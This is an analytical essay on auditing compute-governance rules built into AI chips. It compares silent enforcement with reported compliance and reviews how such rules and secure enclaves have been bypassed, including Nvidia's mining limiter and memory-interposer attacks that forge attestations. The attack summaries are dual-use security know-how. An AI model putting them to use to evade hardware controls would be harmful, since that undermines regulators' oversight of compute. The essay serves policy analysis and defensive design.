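# Auditing rules enforced inside AI chips: silent enforcement compared with reported compliance

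## What silent enforcement is and what a regulator needs to know

Silent enforcement means that a chip applies a rule to its own use and sends no data about its operation to anyone. Policy researchers have proposed it for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A rule built into these chips is hard to avoid because only a handful of companies design and make the advanced ones, and nobody can copy a chip like a program or a dataset. The largest training runs also need these chips in bulk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical figure for a leading developer.

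A chip could be built to limit its links to other chips. Chips sold together in a cabinet of, say, 64 would exchange data at full speed, but their circuitry would make the connection to any other cabinet very slow. Training a large model splits the work over thousands of chips that must continually pass intermediate results to each other, while a finished model that answers questions only takes in and gives out short pieces of text. The buyer could therefore run models and train small ones, but could not join a hundred cabinets into one large training cluster. The chip keeps no record and cannot contact the regulator, so nobody is told if the buyer tries to connect a second cabinet or finds a way around the limit.

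### How the rule holds

The buyer owns the chip and keeps it in a building they control, so the rule has to hold against the chip's own user. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work on chip security aimed instead to protect users from outsiders who wanted their secrets.

The manufacturer burns cryptographic keys into the chip at the factory, including its own public key, which the owner cannot rewrite. Whoever holds the matching private key can sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. In a check called secure boot, the chip uses the public key each time it powers up to verify the signature on its firmware, the low-level code that runs its components, and it starts only if the signature is valid. An owner who edits the firmware to remove the link limit has no private key to sign the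 new version with, so the chip does not start. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a companion feature, rollback protection, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects versions that are too old. Without it, an owner could reinstall an early release that the manufacturer had signed before anyone found its security flaw.

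A rule also needs something that can stop the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), centres its design on a hardened security module. The module checks that the firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip has a current operating licence. If any check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating, so owners have to install repairs to keep using it.

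The keys and the checking code must be protected from the rest of the machine. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and from other software, including the operating system. It can hold an attestation key, a secret key that the device uses to sign statements about its identity, firmware and settings. These signed statements are called attestations, and a remote party can check them much as the chip checks its firmware. A chip under silent enforcement may well be able to produce attestations, but nobody requests them.

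### Two rules that a chip could enforce

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed two such rules in 2024. The link limit is their "Fixed Set". The manufacturer assigns each chip to a group, or pod, and the chip makes fast connections only to the other authorised members of its pod. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips also shut down if they detect changes such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the link out of a pod should be fast enough to carry the text that users send and receive, but slow enough that large training takes something like 100 times longer than on a fully connected cluster. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, which complicates the scheme because somebody has to be able to replace them without letting in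 unauthorised chips.

Offline licensing limits how long or how much a chip can be used. The regulator issues a signed licence for a certain amount of computation, the owner loads it onto the chip, and a meter on the chip counts down. The meter might count clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly proportional to the arithmetic done in training. When the allowance runs out, the chip throttles itself, in RAND's version to 1% of its normal performance. O'Gara and colleagues describe defences against the obvious ways to cheat. The regulator's signature prevents forgery, a serial number that rises with each licence issued stops an owner from loading the same licence twice, and a device number in the licence prevents sharing among chips.

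A regulator could send a "stop" command only to the chips that misbehave, but the owner controls every cable into the building and can block it. If every chip instead runs on a licence that expires, an owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewals, and the chips stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch.

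### What exists on chips today

Many of the parts needed for on-chip enforcement are already on the market. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms and found that Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation. It also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering use by an owner who wants to cheat.

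Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection, NVLink, already supplies the high speed that a Fixed Set needs inside the pod. But as of April 2026, Ansari found no enforced restriction on traffic leaving the pod, and classed limits built into the chip as speculative. Limits imposed through the networking equipment around the chips looked achievable in the near term. Encrypting the traffic between chips is one way for a chip to verify which chips it is connected to. The H100 has dedicated encryption circuits for its connection to the host computer and, according to O'Gara and colleagues, would probably need more of them for NVLink.

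Offline licensing is closer to deployment. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver within a year as a firmware update to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors. But a commercial lock only has to deter customers from using a feature they have not paid for, and CNAS warned that manufacturers do not usually design such locks to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them.

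New chips then have to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get a change into all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. For much of that time, a regulator would be dealing with some chips that have the rule built in and others that never had it.

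### Silence and reporting compared

The usual alternative is reported compliance, in which the chip or its operator regularly reports what the chip is doing to a verifier. The verifier may be a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor that either appoints. Reports can be telemetry, which is data that a device sends automatically about its own state or use. For example, an enclave might sign a count of the operations in each training run and send it to a regulator, who compares it with a legal threshold. American lawmakers have tended to favour reporting. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how buyers use exported chips and collect data from exporters.

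A policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, separates oversight from enforcement, which people often confuse. Oversight means knowing where chips are and what their owners do with them. Enforcement means making a chip less useful for a prohibited purpose, and the proposal lists fixed sets and offline licensing as examples. Silent enforcement is enforcement without oversight. For Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, this would hardly make sense, because enforcing export controls requires the ability to verify compliance. Supporters of silent enforcement can reply that verification is needed only when people are able to break a rule, and that there is nothing to verify if a chip cannot do the prohibited thing.

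The privacy argument for silence builds on that reply. Any report of compliance reveals something about the work, and proving that an operator did *not* do something requires the most information. To show that no training run in a data centre passed a threshold, the operator would have to account for enough workloads to add up to the centre's whole capacity, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. Cryptography can reduce the result to "less than the limit", but someone must still hold the underlying records. A rule in the chip needs no such records because it prevents the violation, so nobody has to identify a violator or gather evidence. Petrie and colleagues therefore judge that rules can be both more secure and more private than verification. In their example, a chip could time a signal to a server at a known place and restrict its own operation if the delay could not confirm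 that it was in a permitted region. The chip would not identify itself, so even the server's operator would not learn where it was.

Data that never leaves a chip cannot leak from a regulator's files or pass to a competitor, and no later government can use it for a purpose nobody agreed to. Keeping data on the chip lets a company protect its training methods and a state protect programmes that it would never open to a rival's inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could also help governments surveil citizens and suppress legitimate activity. Prevention also works against actors whom reports cannot restrain, such as a terrorist group indifferent to punishment or a state strong enough to resist it. Whoever writes the rules easily gains power over every user, as Petrie and colleagues concede, but that objection applies to any rule in a chip, silent or not.

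All of this assumes that nobody can bypass the rule. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for a compliance processor on the device, required first that there be no technically viable way to bypass the rule and keep the chip working, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering.

Hardware that falls well short of that standard can still be useful to a regulator who inspects it. Interfering with a tamper-evident device leaves a trace that an inspector can find, like a broken seal. A tamper-resistant device makes interference hard, or disables itself in response. CNAS thought tamper-evident chips were a relatively feasible next step, and sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari also prefers tamper-evident assurance, modelled on nuclear inspections, to absolute tamper-proofing. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper-evident chips for verifying claims about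 how developers have used them, but want chips that disable themselves where the aim is to restrict future use.

Purely silent enforcement gains nothing from tamper-evident seals, the cheaper kind of protection, because no inspector enters the data centre to see whether a seal is broken. The hardware therefore has to meet a higher standard, because the mechanism must hold for years against owners who can work on it undisturbed.

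### The four questions

Suppose the link limit has been compulsory on new chips for three years and a minister asks the regulator whether it is working. The regulator would need to answer four questions.

1. Is the rule installed? The chips that left the factory may or may not contain the limit that the law requires.
2. Does it still work? A firmware update may have broken the limit, or researchers may have published an attack on it.
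3. Has anyone tampered with this chip? Here the regulator needs to know about one particular device in one particular building.
4. How many chips evade the rule? The evasion rate is the share of the chips covered by the rule on which somebody is breaking or bypassing it.

A rule can also stop working even if every chip obeys it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) questions whether Fixed Sets will remain useful, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A link limit based on one year's training methods may therefore do little to restrict training as methods improve.

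How much owners gain from a given evasion rate depends on the rule. If they defeat the licence on 5% of chips, they gain unlicensed use of those chips. Under a Fixed Set, the same rate may gain them far more. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which the owner splits a training run across many pods and compromises only a few devices, which carry the averaged results of each training step between pods. Most of the chips in that illegal cluster would be intact and would pass any examination.

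A laboratory test, the natural way to certify a product, covers little of what a regulator needs to know. Engineers can try to load unsigned firmware onto a new chip, try to connect it to a chip outside its pod, and let its licence run out. Good results settle the first question, provided that the chips on sale match the ones tested. They settle only part of the second, because they show that the rule worked on the day of the test, with that firmware, against the attacks the engineers thought of. The test doesn't cover attacks invented later, and one of those may be a class break, a single method that defeats every chip of the design.

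The test provides almost no information on the third and fourth questions, because the tampering happens after it. Suppose a laboratory passes 50 new chips and the manufacturer then sells 100,000. If buyers strip the limit from 5,000 of them over the next two years, the evasion rate is 5%, but the laboratory's certificate would be the same if they had stripped it from none or from half. A design that resisted strong attacks in the laboratory gives some reason to expect fewer successful attacks in the field, but a silent chip sends no data that a regulator could use to check that expectation.

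Hybrid designs use silent enforcement day to day and add an audit feature that operates only at certain times. With random inspection, inspectors examine a sample of chips for signs of tampering. With an on-device log, the chip stores a tamper-evident record of its operation for a verifier to read later. With on-demand attestation, the chip signs a statement of its identity, firmware and settings when a verifier asks for one, and otherwise sends nothing.

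## What a silent chip can tell, and how one flaw defeats a whole product line

A regulator who has heard nothing from 100,000 chips for three years would be wrong to take the silence as good news. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

### Why silence leaves the odds unchanged

Suppose the regulator begins with a 10% suspicion that the link limit no longer works. To revise that figure, the regulator asks how likely the evidence would be if the limit were broken, and how likely it would be if the limit worked. A silent chip sends nothing in either case, so both probabilities are 1:

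P(broken | silence) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.10

The suspicion stays at 10%, and it would stay there however many chips were silent and for however long.

Now suppose that the chips send in the result of a self-test, and that a break would show up in the report 80% of the time. A broken limit then produces a clean report 20% of the time. A working limit always produces one, if there are no false alarms:

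P(broken | clean report) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022

One clean report cuts the suspicion from 10% to about 2.2%. A second would cut it to about 0.4% if it had an independent 80% chance of catching the break. But a self-test that can't detect a certain kind of break will miss it every month, so further clean reports add nothing. If whoever breaks the limit can also forge the reports, a broken chip sends a clean report every time, just as a working one does, and the suspicion goes back to 10%.

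The regulator's suspicion should grow with time, because attackers keep working. If each year brings a 10% chance that somebody finds a way around the limit, the chance that a method exists is 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three. Clean reports could lower that estimate, but a silent chip's lack of reports can't. Silence is evidence only when a working chip would have sent something, which is why a missing report is suspicious under reported compliance.

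Some supporters of on-chip rules accept that a few owners will get around them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a set of policy proposals, recommends firmware locks as an imperfect way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. This aim is sensible, but it makes success a matter of degree, so a government would need to estimate the evasion rate to know whether the locks are worth having. Silent chips provide no data for that estimate.

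### Who complains when the rule goes wrong

Users sometimes tell the manufacturer about errors in a silent rule, but nearly always when the rule has blocked something it should allow. Suppose a chip in a pod burns out, a technician fits an authorised replacement, and the link limit wrongly rejects it. The laboratory loses a week of work and calls the manufacturer. If the limit instead fails to stop an owner from joining two cabinets, the owner gains a larger cluster and has every reason to keep quiet, and nobody else is in a position to notice the failure.

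A complaint is evidence that the rule is still active, at least on that chip. A lack of complaints is ambiguous, because neither a well-tuned rule nor an inactive one affects lawful users. If a faulty update switched off the link limit on every chip, the manufacturer's support desk would receive fewer complaints and might record the drop as an improvement.

Manufacturers who respond to complaints will also tend to loosen the rule. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, explains in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that an alarm that catches more attacks also goes off more often by mistake. Some security modules destroy their keys if they get too cold, as a defence against attackers who freeze them, but an aircraft hold can reach −40°C, and modules that Anderson's team bought on eBay were dead on arrival. Smartcards that detected abnormal clock speeds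 also had false alarms, because the clock signals from cheap card readers fluctuated wildly at power-up. Customers will report a dead module or a rejected card, but the designer may never learn of an attack that the alarm missed, so most of the pressure is towards fewer alarms.

### One flaw, every chip

How fast a hidden failure can spread depends on the kind of attack. *Class Breaks*, a 2017 post by the American security technologist Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, uses locks to explain a class break, which is a flaw that defeats a whole class of systems. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. But an attacker may find a design flaw in electronic hotel locks and make a key card that opens every door. The attacker can also turn the method into software and give it to people with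 no skill.

Anderson's examples show how a system's design determines how much an attacker gains from one successful attack. Pay-TV cards often shared a single secret key, so whoever extracted it could make counterfeit cards in large numbers. Someone who breaks into the chip on a bank card can loot only that account. When people reverse-engineered car remote keys, the resulting class breaks (attacks that work on every device of a type) notably increased car theft. Anderson thinks the main question about protected hardware is how to stop attacks from scaling.

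Suppose buyers own 100,000 chips with the link limit, and removing it takes a skilled team three days of laboratory work per chip. Ten teams would need 300 days to remove it from a thousand chips, which would bring the evasion rate to 1%. They would also need premises, equipment and specialists, any of which might attract attention. Now suppose instead that someone finds a flaw in the firmware and writes a program to exploit it. Finding the flaw might take a year, but the owner of a thousand chips could then run the program on all of them in an afternoon, and anyone else with a copy could do the same on their own chips. From then on, the evasion rate would depend mainly on how many owners want to evade the limit.

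Schneier likens separate break-ins to burglaries and house fires, which strike a few homes in a town each year, and class breaks to floods, which strike every home or none. If attackers defeat 1% of chips every year, the evasion rate rises slowly and last year's estimate is still roughly right. If there is instead a 1% chance each year that someone defeats every chip, the expected loss in the first year is the same, but the true rate will probably be zero for decades and may then jump to 100% within days. An estimate from before the jump would be useless, and a silent chip would give no sign of the jump. Schneier also points out that attackers, unlike floods, search for weaknesses that allow class breaks.

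In his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001), Schneier described how one person may find a flaw and tell nobody, and another may find it again months later. The danger grows as the news spreads, but a regulator also faces a risk while the flaw is secret, because a single large buyer who knows how to exploit it could build an illegal cluster.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Nvidia put a silent rule on a mass-market processor in 2021. At the time, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having graphics cards repeat a calculation called hashing, and these miners were competing for cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. On 18 February, Nvidia announced the rule for its RTX 3060 graphics card in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a week before the card went on sale. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect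 Ethereum mining and slow it by around 50%. The announcement did not mention any report to Nvidia when this happened.

Nvidia expressed confidence that the limit would hold. Review Geek's *Of Course NVIDIA's Attempt to Limit Cryptocurrency Mining Immediately Failed* quotes its head of communications saying the limit was "not just a driver thing", because a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented its removal. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that the company also ruled out restoring full speed with an older driver.

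Nvidia itself undid the limit by mistake less than three weeks after the launch. It released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and to members of Microsoft's programme for trying out early versions of Windows. The driver accidentally included code, meant for internal use, that removed the limit in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) points out that the driver also had no expiry date, so miners could expect to use it indefinitely.

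The public found out because people measured how fast their cards were mining. Rumours of a hack had circulated for days, but Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reported that some of the supposed hackers were mining a different currency. On 15 March the Japanese site PC Watch reported a real failure, which two German sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, confirmed. Notebookcheck put the speed at 25 million hashes per second with the limit and 45 to 50 million without it. Nvidia admitted the mistake and withdrew the driver, but numerous copies were online by the day after the news broke, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The damage was limited because, as Smith noted, some other checks in the driver still worked and it ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred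 Linux.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to three more models, as Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced. The limit applied only to newly manufactured cards, not to those customers already owned. TechRadar's *The light hash rate Nvidia RTX 3080 is real* reported that the RTX 3060 would also get an improved version of the limiter.

NiceHash, a mining software company, defeated this version in stages. In August 2021 it announced that it could restore 70% of full mining performance, and on 7 May 2022 it announced on Twitter that it could restore all of it. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported that an outside party had verified the claim of a full unlock. Twelve days later, on 19 May, NiceHash released software that reached 90% of full performance on two models with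 a third version of the limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). NiceHash did not explain how its full unlock worked, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to repair the limiter, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*.

Journalists with test cards exposed the first failure, and NiceHash advertised the second to attract customers. A regulator of AI chips could not count on either kind of disclosure. Anyone could buy an RTX 3060 and measure its speed, but few outsiders own a cluster on which to test a link limit. A developer that had secretly defeated the limit on 10,000 chips would also have a great deal to lose from publicity.

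The episode is weaker evidence about how long a link limit would last. Nvidia's limiter had to detect one kind of program among all those a card might run, and part of it was in software. A limit in the circuitry would not need to detect a program and might be much harder to remove. But if firmware controlled it, the limit would still depend on the manufacturer's signature, and the 2021 accident shows that a manufacturer can sign the wrong file.

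### Repairing a chip that never connects

After a break, a manufacturer can patch the flaw, stop chips from returning to the old firmware, and revoke any stolen keys. These remedies work quickly on a phone that connects to its manufacturer every day, but many AI chips could spend their entire service life in a building with no outside connection.

A patch is a new, signed version of the firmware. If a chip is unconnected, someone has to carry the patch into the building and install it. An owner who profits from the flaw won't do this, and an honest owner may put it off to avoid interrupting work. Under silent enforcement, the regulator can't see how many chips have the patch, so even a good patch leaves the evasion rate unknown. No patch can repair flaws in the circuitry or in code that the factory made permanent, such as the start-up code of some game consoles. The regulator then has to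 wait years for new chips to replace the old ones.

Rollback protection helps only after a chip installs the patch, because installing it raises the oldest version the chip will accept. A chip that never receives the patch continues to accept the flawed version. Nvidia's test driver exposed a similar gap, because withdrawing the file from a website did not stop cards from accepting it.

Revocation depends on which key the attacker has. If it is the manufacturer's signing key, every chip has to stop trusting it, and a chip that doesn't receive the revocation will accept whatever the attacker signs. If it is one chip's attestation key, the verifier can add it to a list of rejected keys without contacting the chip. But that only helps if a verifier sometimes asks for attestations. Under purely silent enforcement nobody does, so revoking an attestation key has no effect on what the chip can do.

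Pay-TV companies faced much the same problem with cards in their customers' homes. Anderson writes that some early systems gave each new customer every channel and later broadcast messages to cancel the ones the customer had not paid for. Customers found a way to keep the messages from reaching the card. Another technique worked better for a time. When pirate cards appeared on the market, the company broadcast a command that made legitimate cards switch to new keys already in their memory. Customers gained nothing by blocking this command, because a card that missed it no longer worked. The pirates' customers lost their channels until somebody repeated the attack.

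A repair is thus much easier to deliver if the owner needs something that comes with it. An expiring licence creates such a need even at a site with no network connection, because the owner has to obtain renewals. The link limit creates no such need, because its chips keep working at full speed inside the pod without updates. Anderson judges that devices can manage with much less stringent protection if at least one of the two devices communicating goes online occasionally. A chip with a link limit and no other contact does not meet that condition, so its original defences have to last as long as the chip does.

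### Thousands of locks on one chip

Since repair is so difficult, a manufacturer might try to build chips that no single flaw can unlock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Each block performs a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. It also holds a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. While the allowance is zero, the block does not work and the computation fails.

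Only a licence can raise the allowance. To request one, the block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that grants permission, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. Each request has a different number, so the owner cannot use a licence twice. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100.

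An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defences. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this advantage by making the attacker defeat block after block without damaging the circuits around them. One method of attack is fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes an error that weakens its security. If an attacker could make any one block skip its licence check 99% of the time, the chance of succeeding against 1,000 blocks at once would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

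That calculation assumes the blocks fail independently. If they all share a design flaw, an attacker who can exploit it in one block can exploit it in all of them, and the other 999 add no protection. The table sorts the main attacks in Petrie's analysis by whether extra copies of the same block make them harder.

| Attack | Do extra copies help? | Petrie's countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the circuits | Yes, each chip needs thousands of precise edits | Place security circuits beside the essential ones, so that edits risk damage |
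| Fault injection | Yes, if blocks fail separately | Vary the timing between blocks; add detectors |
| Exploiting a logic flaw in the blocks | No | Use several block designs |
| Using only parts of the chip that no block controls | No | Audit the layout |
| Breaking the signature algorithm | No | Use several algorithms, and some blocks with no cryptography |
| Stealing the authority's private key | No | Require several parties to sign; give each batch of chips its own key |
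| Adding a back door at the factory | No | Audit the design; take a sample of chips apart |

An attacker gains nothing against the main design by trying to extract a secret from the chip, because the blocks contain only a public key. If every chip held the same secret, extracting it from one would be a class break.

To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes mixing different kinds of block on the same chip. One kind would use no cryptography. The authority and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain the 50 that the block requested. Petrie calculates that five years of licences could expose half the bits, after which guessing a valid licence at one attempt per second would take about a year. Mixing designs could help a lot. If an attacker had to defeat three designs, each with an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three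 were flawed would be 0.1%.

Some weaknesses would affect every kind of block. A calculation that bypasses the blocks is unaffected by what is inside them. A stolen signing key is particularly serious because the matching public key is built into the circuitry, so nobody can replace it on chips already sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists forged licences among the main risks to enforcement, and the thief's licences would be indistinguishable from real ones. Separate keys for each batch would limit the loss to one batch instead of the whole product line, but a batch might still be a very large number of chips. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authority's keys, the chips would stop permanently, though the regulator would at least find out at once.

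The proposal therefore helps most against physical bypass. An attacker would have to make thousands of changes to each chip instead of one, a serious obstacle for the opponent Petrie mainly has in mind, a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The proposal makes class breaks less likely but can't rule them out. Ansari also points out that the blocks lie exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Ansari compares this with putting enforcement in one processor inside a sealed enclosure, which is easier to harden but leaves an attacker with only one thing to defeat.

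## How secure enclaves have stood up to physical attack

A chip vendor asked why a rule will hold for years in the owner's building will probably point to a secure enclave. A regulator can check that assurance against most of a decade of published attacks on enclaves. Nearly all of this research concerns the main processors of ordinary servers. Intel's SGX shields a single program from the rest of the machine, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a customer rents from a cloud company.

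### Attacks before 2025

Foreshadow, in 2018, extracted SGX attestation keys using only software. Intel patched the flaw and replaced the keys. Plundervolt, in 2019, also ran from software, but it worked by injecting faults, and Intel's update locked the settings it relied on. VoltPillager, in 2021, produced similar faults with a cheap device attached to the motherboard. Intel did not fix this flaw because, in its view, SGX did not promise to stop an attacker who opens the case. Intel had patched SGX repeatedly by the time *SGX.fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues) reviewed the product's history.

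AMD's enclaves have a similar history. In 2021, researchers in Berlin used fault injection against the small security processor inside AMD's server chips and extracted the keys that its attestations depend on. The BadRAM attack followed in 2024, using equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded with firmware that checks a server's memory more carefully at start-up.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

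In autumn 2025 two research groups published three attacks that used a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. The first, Battering RAM, broke SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. KU Leuven, which built the device with researchers in Birmingham, put its cost at less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks, and the attacker switches it on afterwards.

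The second, WireTap, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It used second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the researchers then used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and obtained its secret seed.

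Researchers at the same two universities extended the work to current servers with DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, again for less than $1,000. The Ritual engineer says this takes about 15 minutes. In one test, the researchers signed a TDX report full of nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust level. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

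In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described a smaller device, a circuit board that an attacker can install in minutes. Earlier DDR5 devices needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* says the board costs under $200 and that the attacker also needs control of the server's software. The researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations on TDX, but the effect on SEV-SNP was more limited.

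Other attacks of 2026 needed no equipment. StackWarp let whoever runs a server execute malicious code inside a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD had issued the main updates before the disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which requires only malicious firmware on the motherboard. It worked every time they tried it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates, but by September *Mior* (2026) had described another software-only way to forge SEV-SNP attestations. *SKYFALL*, also from 2026, uses privileged software to extract data from protected virtual machines.

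The table compares the four memory attacks with Fabricked.

| Attack | Products | Access and equipment | What the attacker gained | Warning in the machine's own reports | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Physical access; about $50 | Ability to read and change protected memory | None at start-up | Outside the threat model; Intel offers partial protection on newer chips |
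| WireTap (2025) | SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access; under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Attestation key | None; forged reports pass | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access; under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Intel attestation keys; secrets from AMD virtual machines | None; forged Intel reports pass at the top trust level | Outside the threat model; no fix |
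| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of motherboard firmware; no equipment | Access to protected memory; forged attestations | None; the processor reports a normal start | Firmware updates |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access and software control; under $200 | On TDX, full control and forged attestations; less on SEV-SNP | None on TDX, where the attacker can forge the report | Outside the threat model |

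An owner already has all the access listed in the access column. The company that runs the data centre controls the server's software and can open the server any day, while a burglar would struggle to get both that control and a few minutes inside.

The reports also gave no warning in any of the five cases. Physical traces may be easier to find. An inspector who opened a server during a memory attack could see the device, but the owner decides when to remove it. Attackers no longer need the device once they have a key, and a later inspector would have to rely on signs that somebody had opened the machine.

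The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance, because a well-forged attestation report looks genuine.

### Attestation on Nvidia's chips

These attacks broke server processors, but they also matter for AI chips because an Nvidia chip depends on the server around it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the enclave features of an Nvidia GPU (the type of processor most AI companies use) require an enclave on the host's main processor, which makes the GPU's attestation possible. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier checks a report from a Blackwell GPU together with an Intel TDX report. Nvidia's threat model also inherits the assumptions of the Intel or AMD enclave, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025),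 a security study of the system.

Chuang and colleagues exploited this dependence. They forged the Intel report with a stolen Intel key. They did not need to break into an Nvidia chip, because they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Their machine passed the combined check while running AI workloads with no enclave protection.

The result is partly reassuring for a rule built into the GPU. A link limit in the GPU's own circuitry would keep working after an attacker compromised the server's main processor. A large AI chip's memory also sits in the same package as its processor, so an attacker can't simply fit a device into a memory slot.

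The result is more worrying for an audit, because a verifier who accepted the combined report would have approved a machine based on someone else's GPU. A regulator should therefore ask the vendor whether the AI chip can sign its own reports with a key that never passes through the host, and how the verifier knows which chip signed.

Protection against physical attack may also differ between generations of one product. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the H100 leaves its memory and NVLink connections unencrypted, but its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

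### A bypassed rule and a stolen key

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, and an owner breaks into the enclave of one and switches off its licence meter. That chip can now compute without limit, but the rule is still enforced on the other 99,999. The owner has to repeat the attack on each additional chip, unless it is a class break, meaning it works on every chip of the same design, and can be run as software.

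A stolen attestation key lets a chip that no longer enforces its rule report that it is intact, but the key can't turn off the enforcement itself. Whoever holds the key can sign with it on any computer.

The attestation key is useless to a cheating owner under purely silent enforcement, because nobody asks for attestations. Under reported compliance, or in a hybrid design that uses attestation, the key may be more useful than the bypass, because an owner who only bypasses the rule risks discovery at the next request, and the key lets them give answers that pass verification every time. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the attestation key was exposed, not just that the enclave was compromised.

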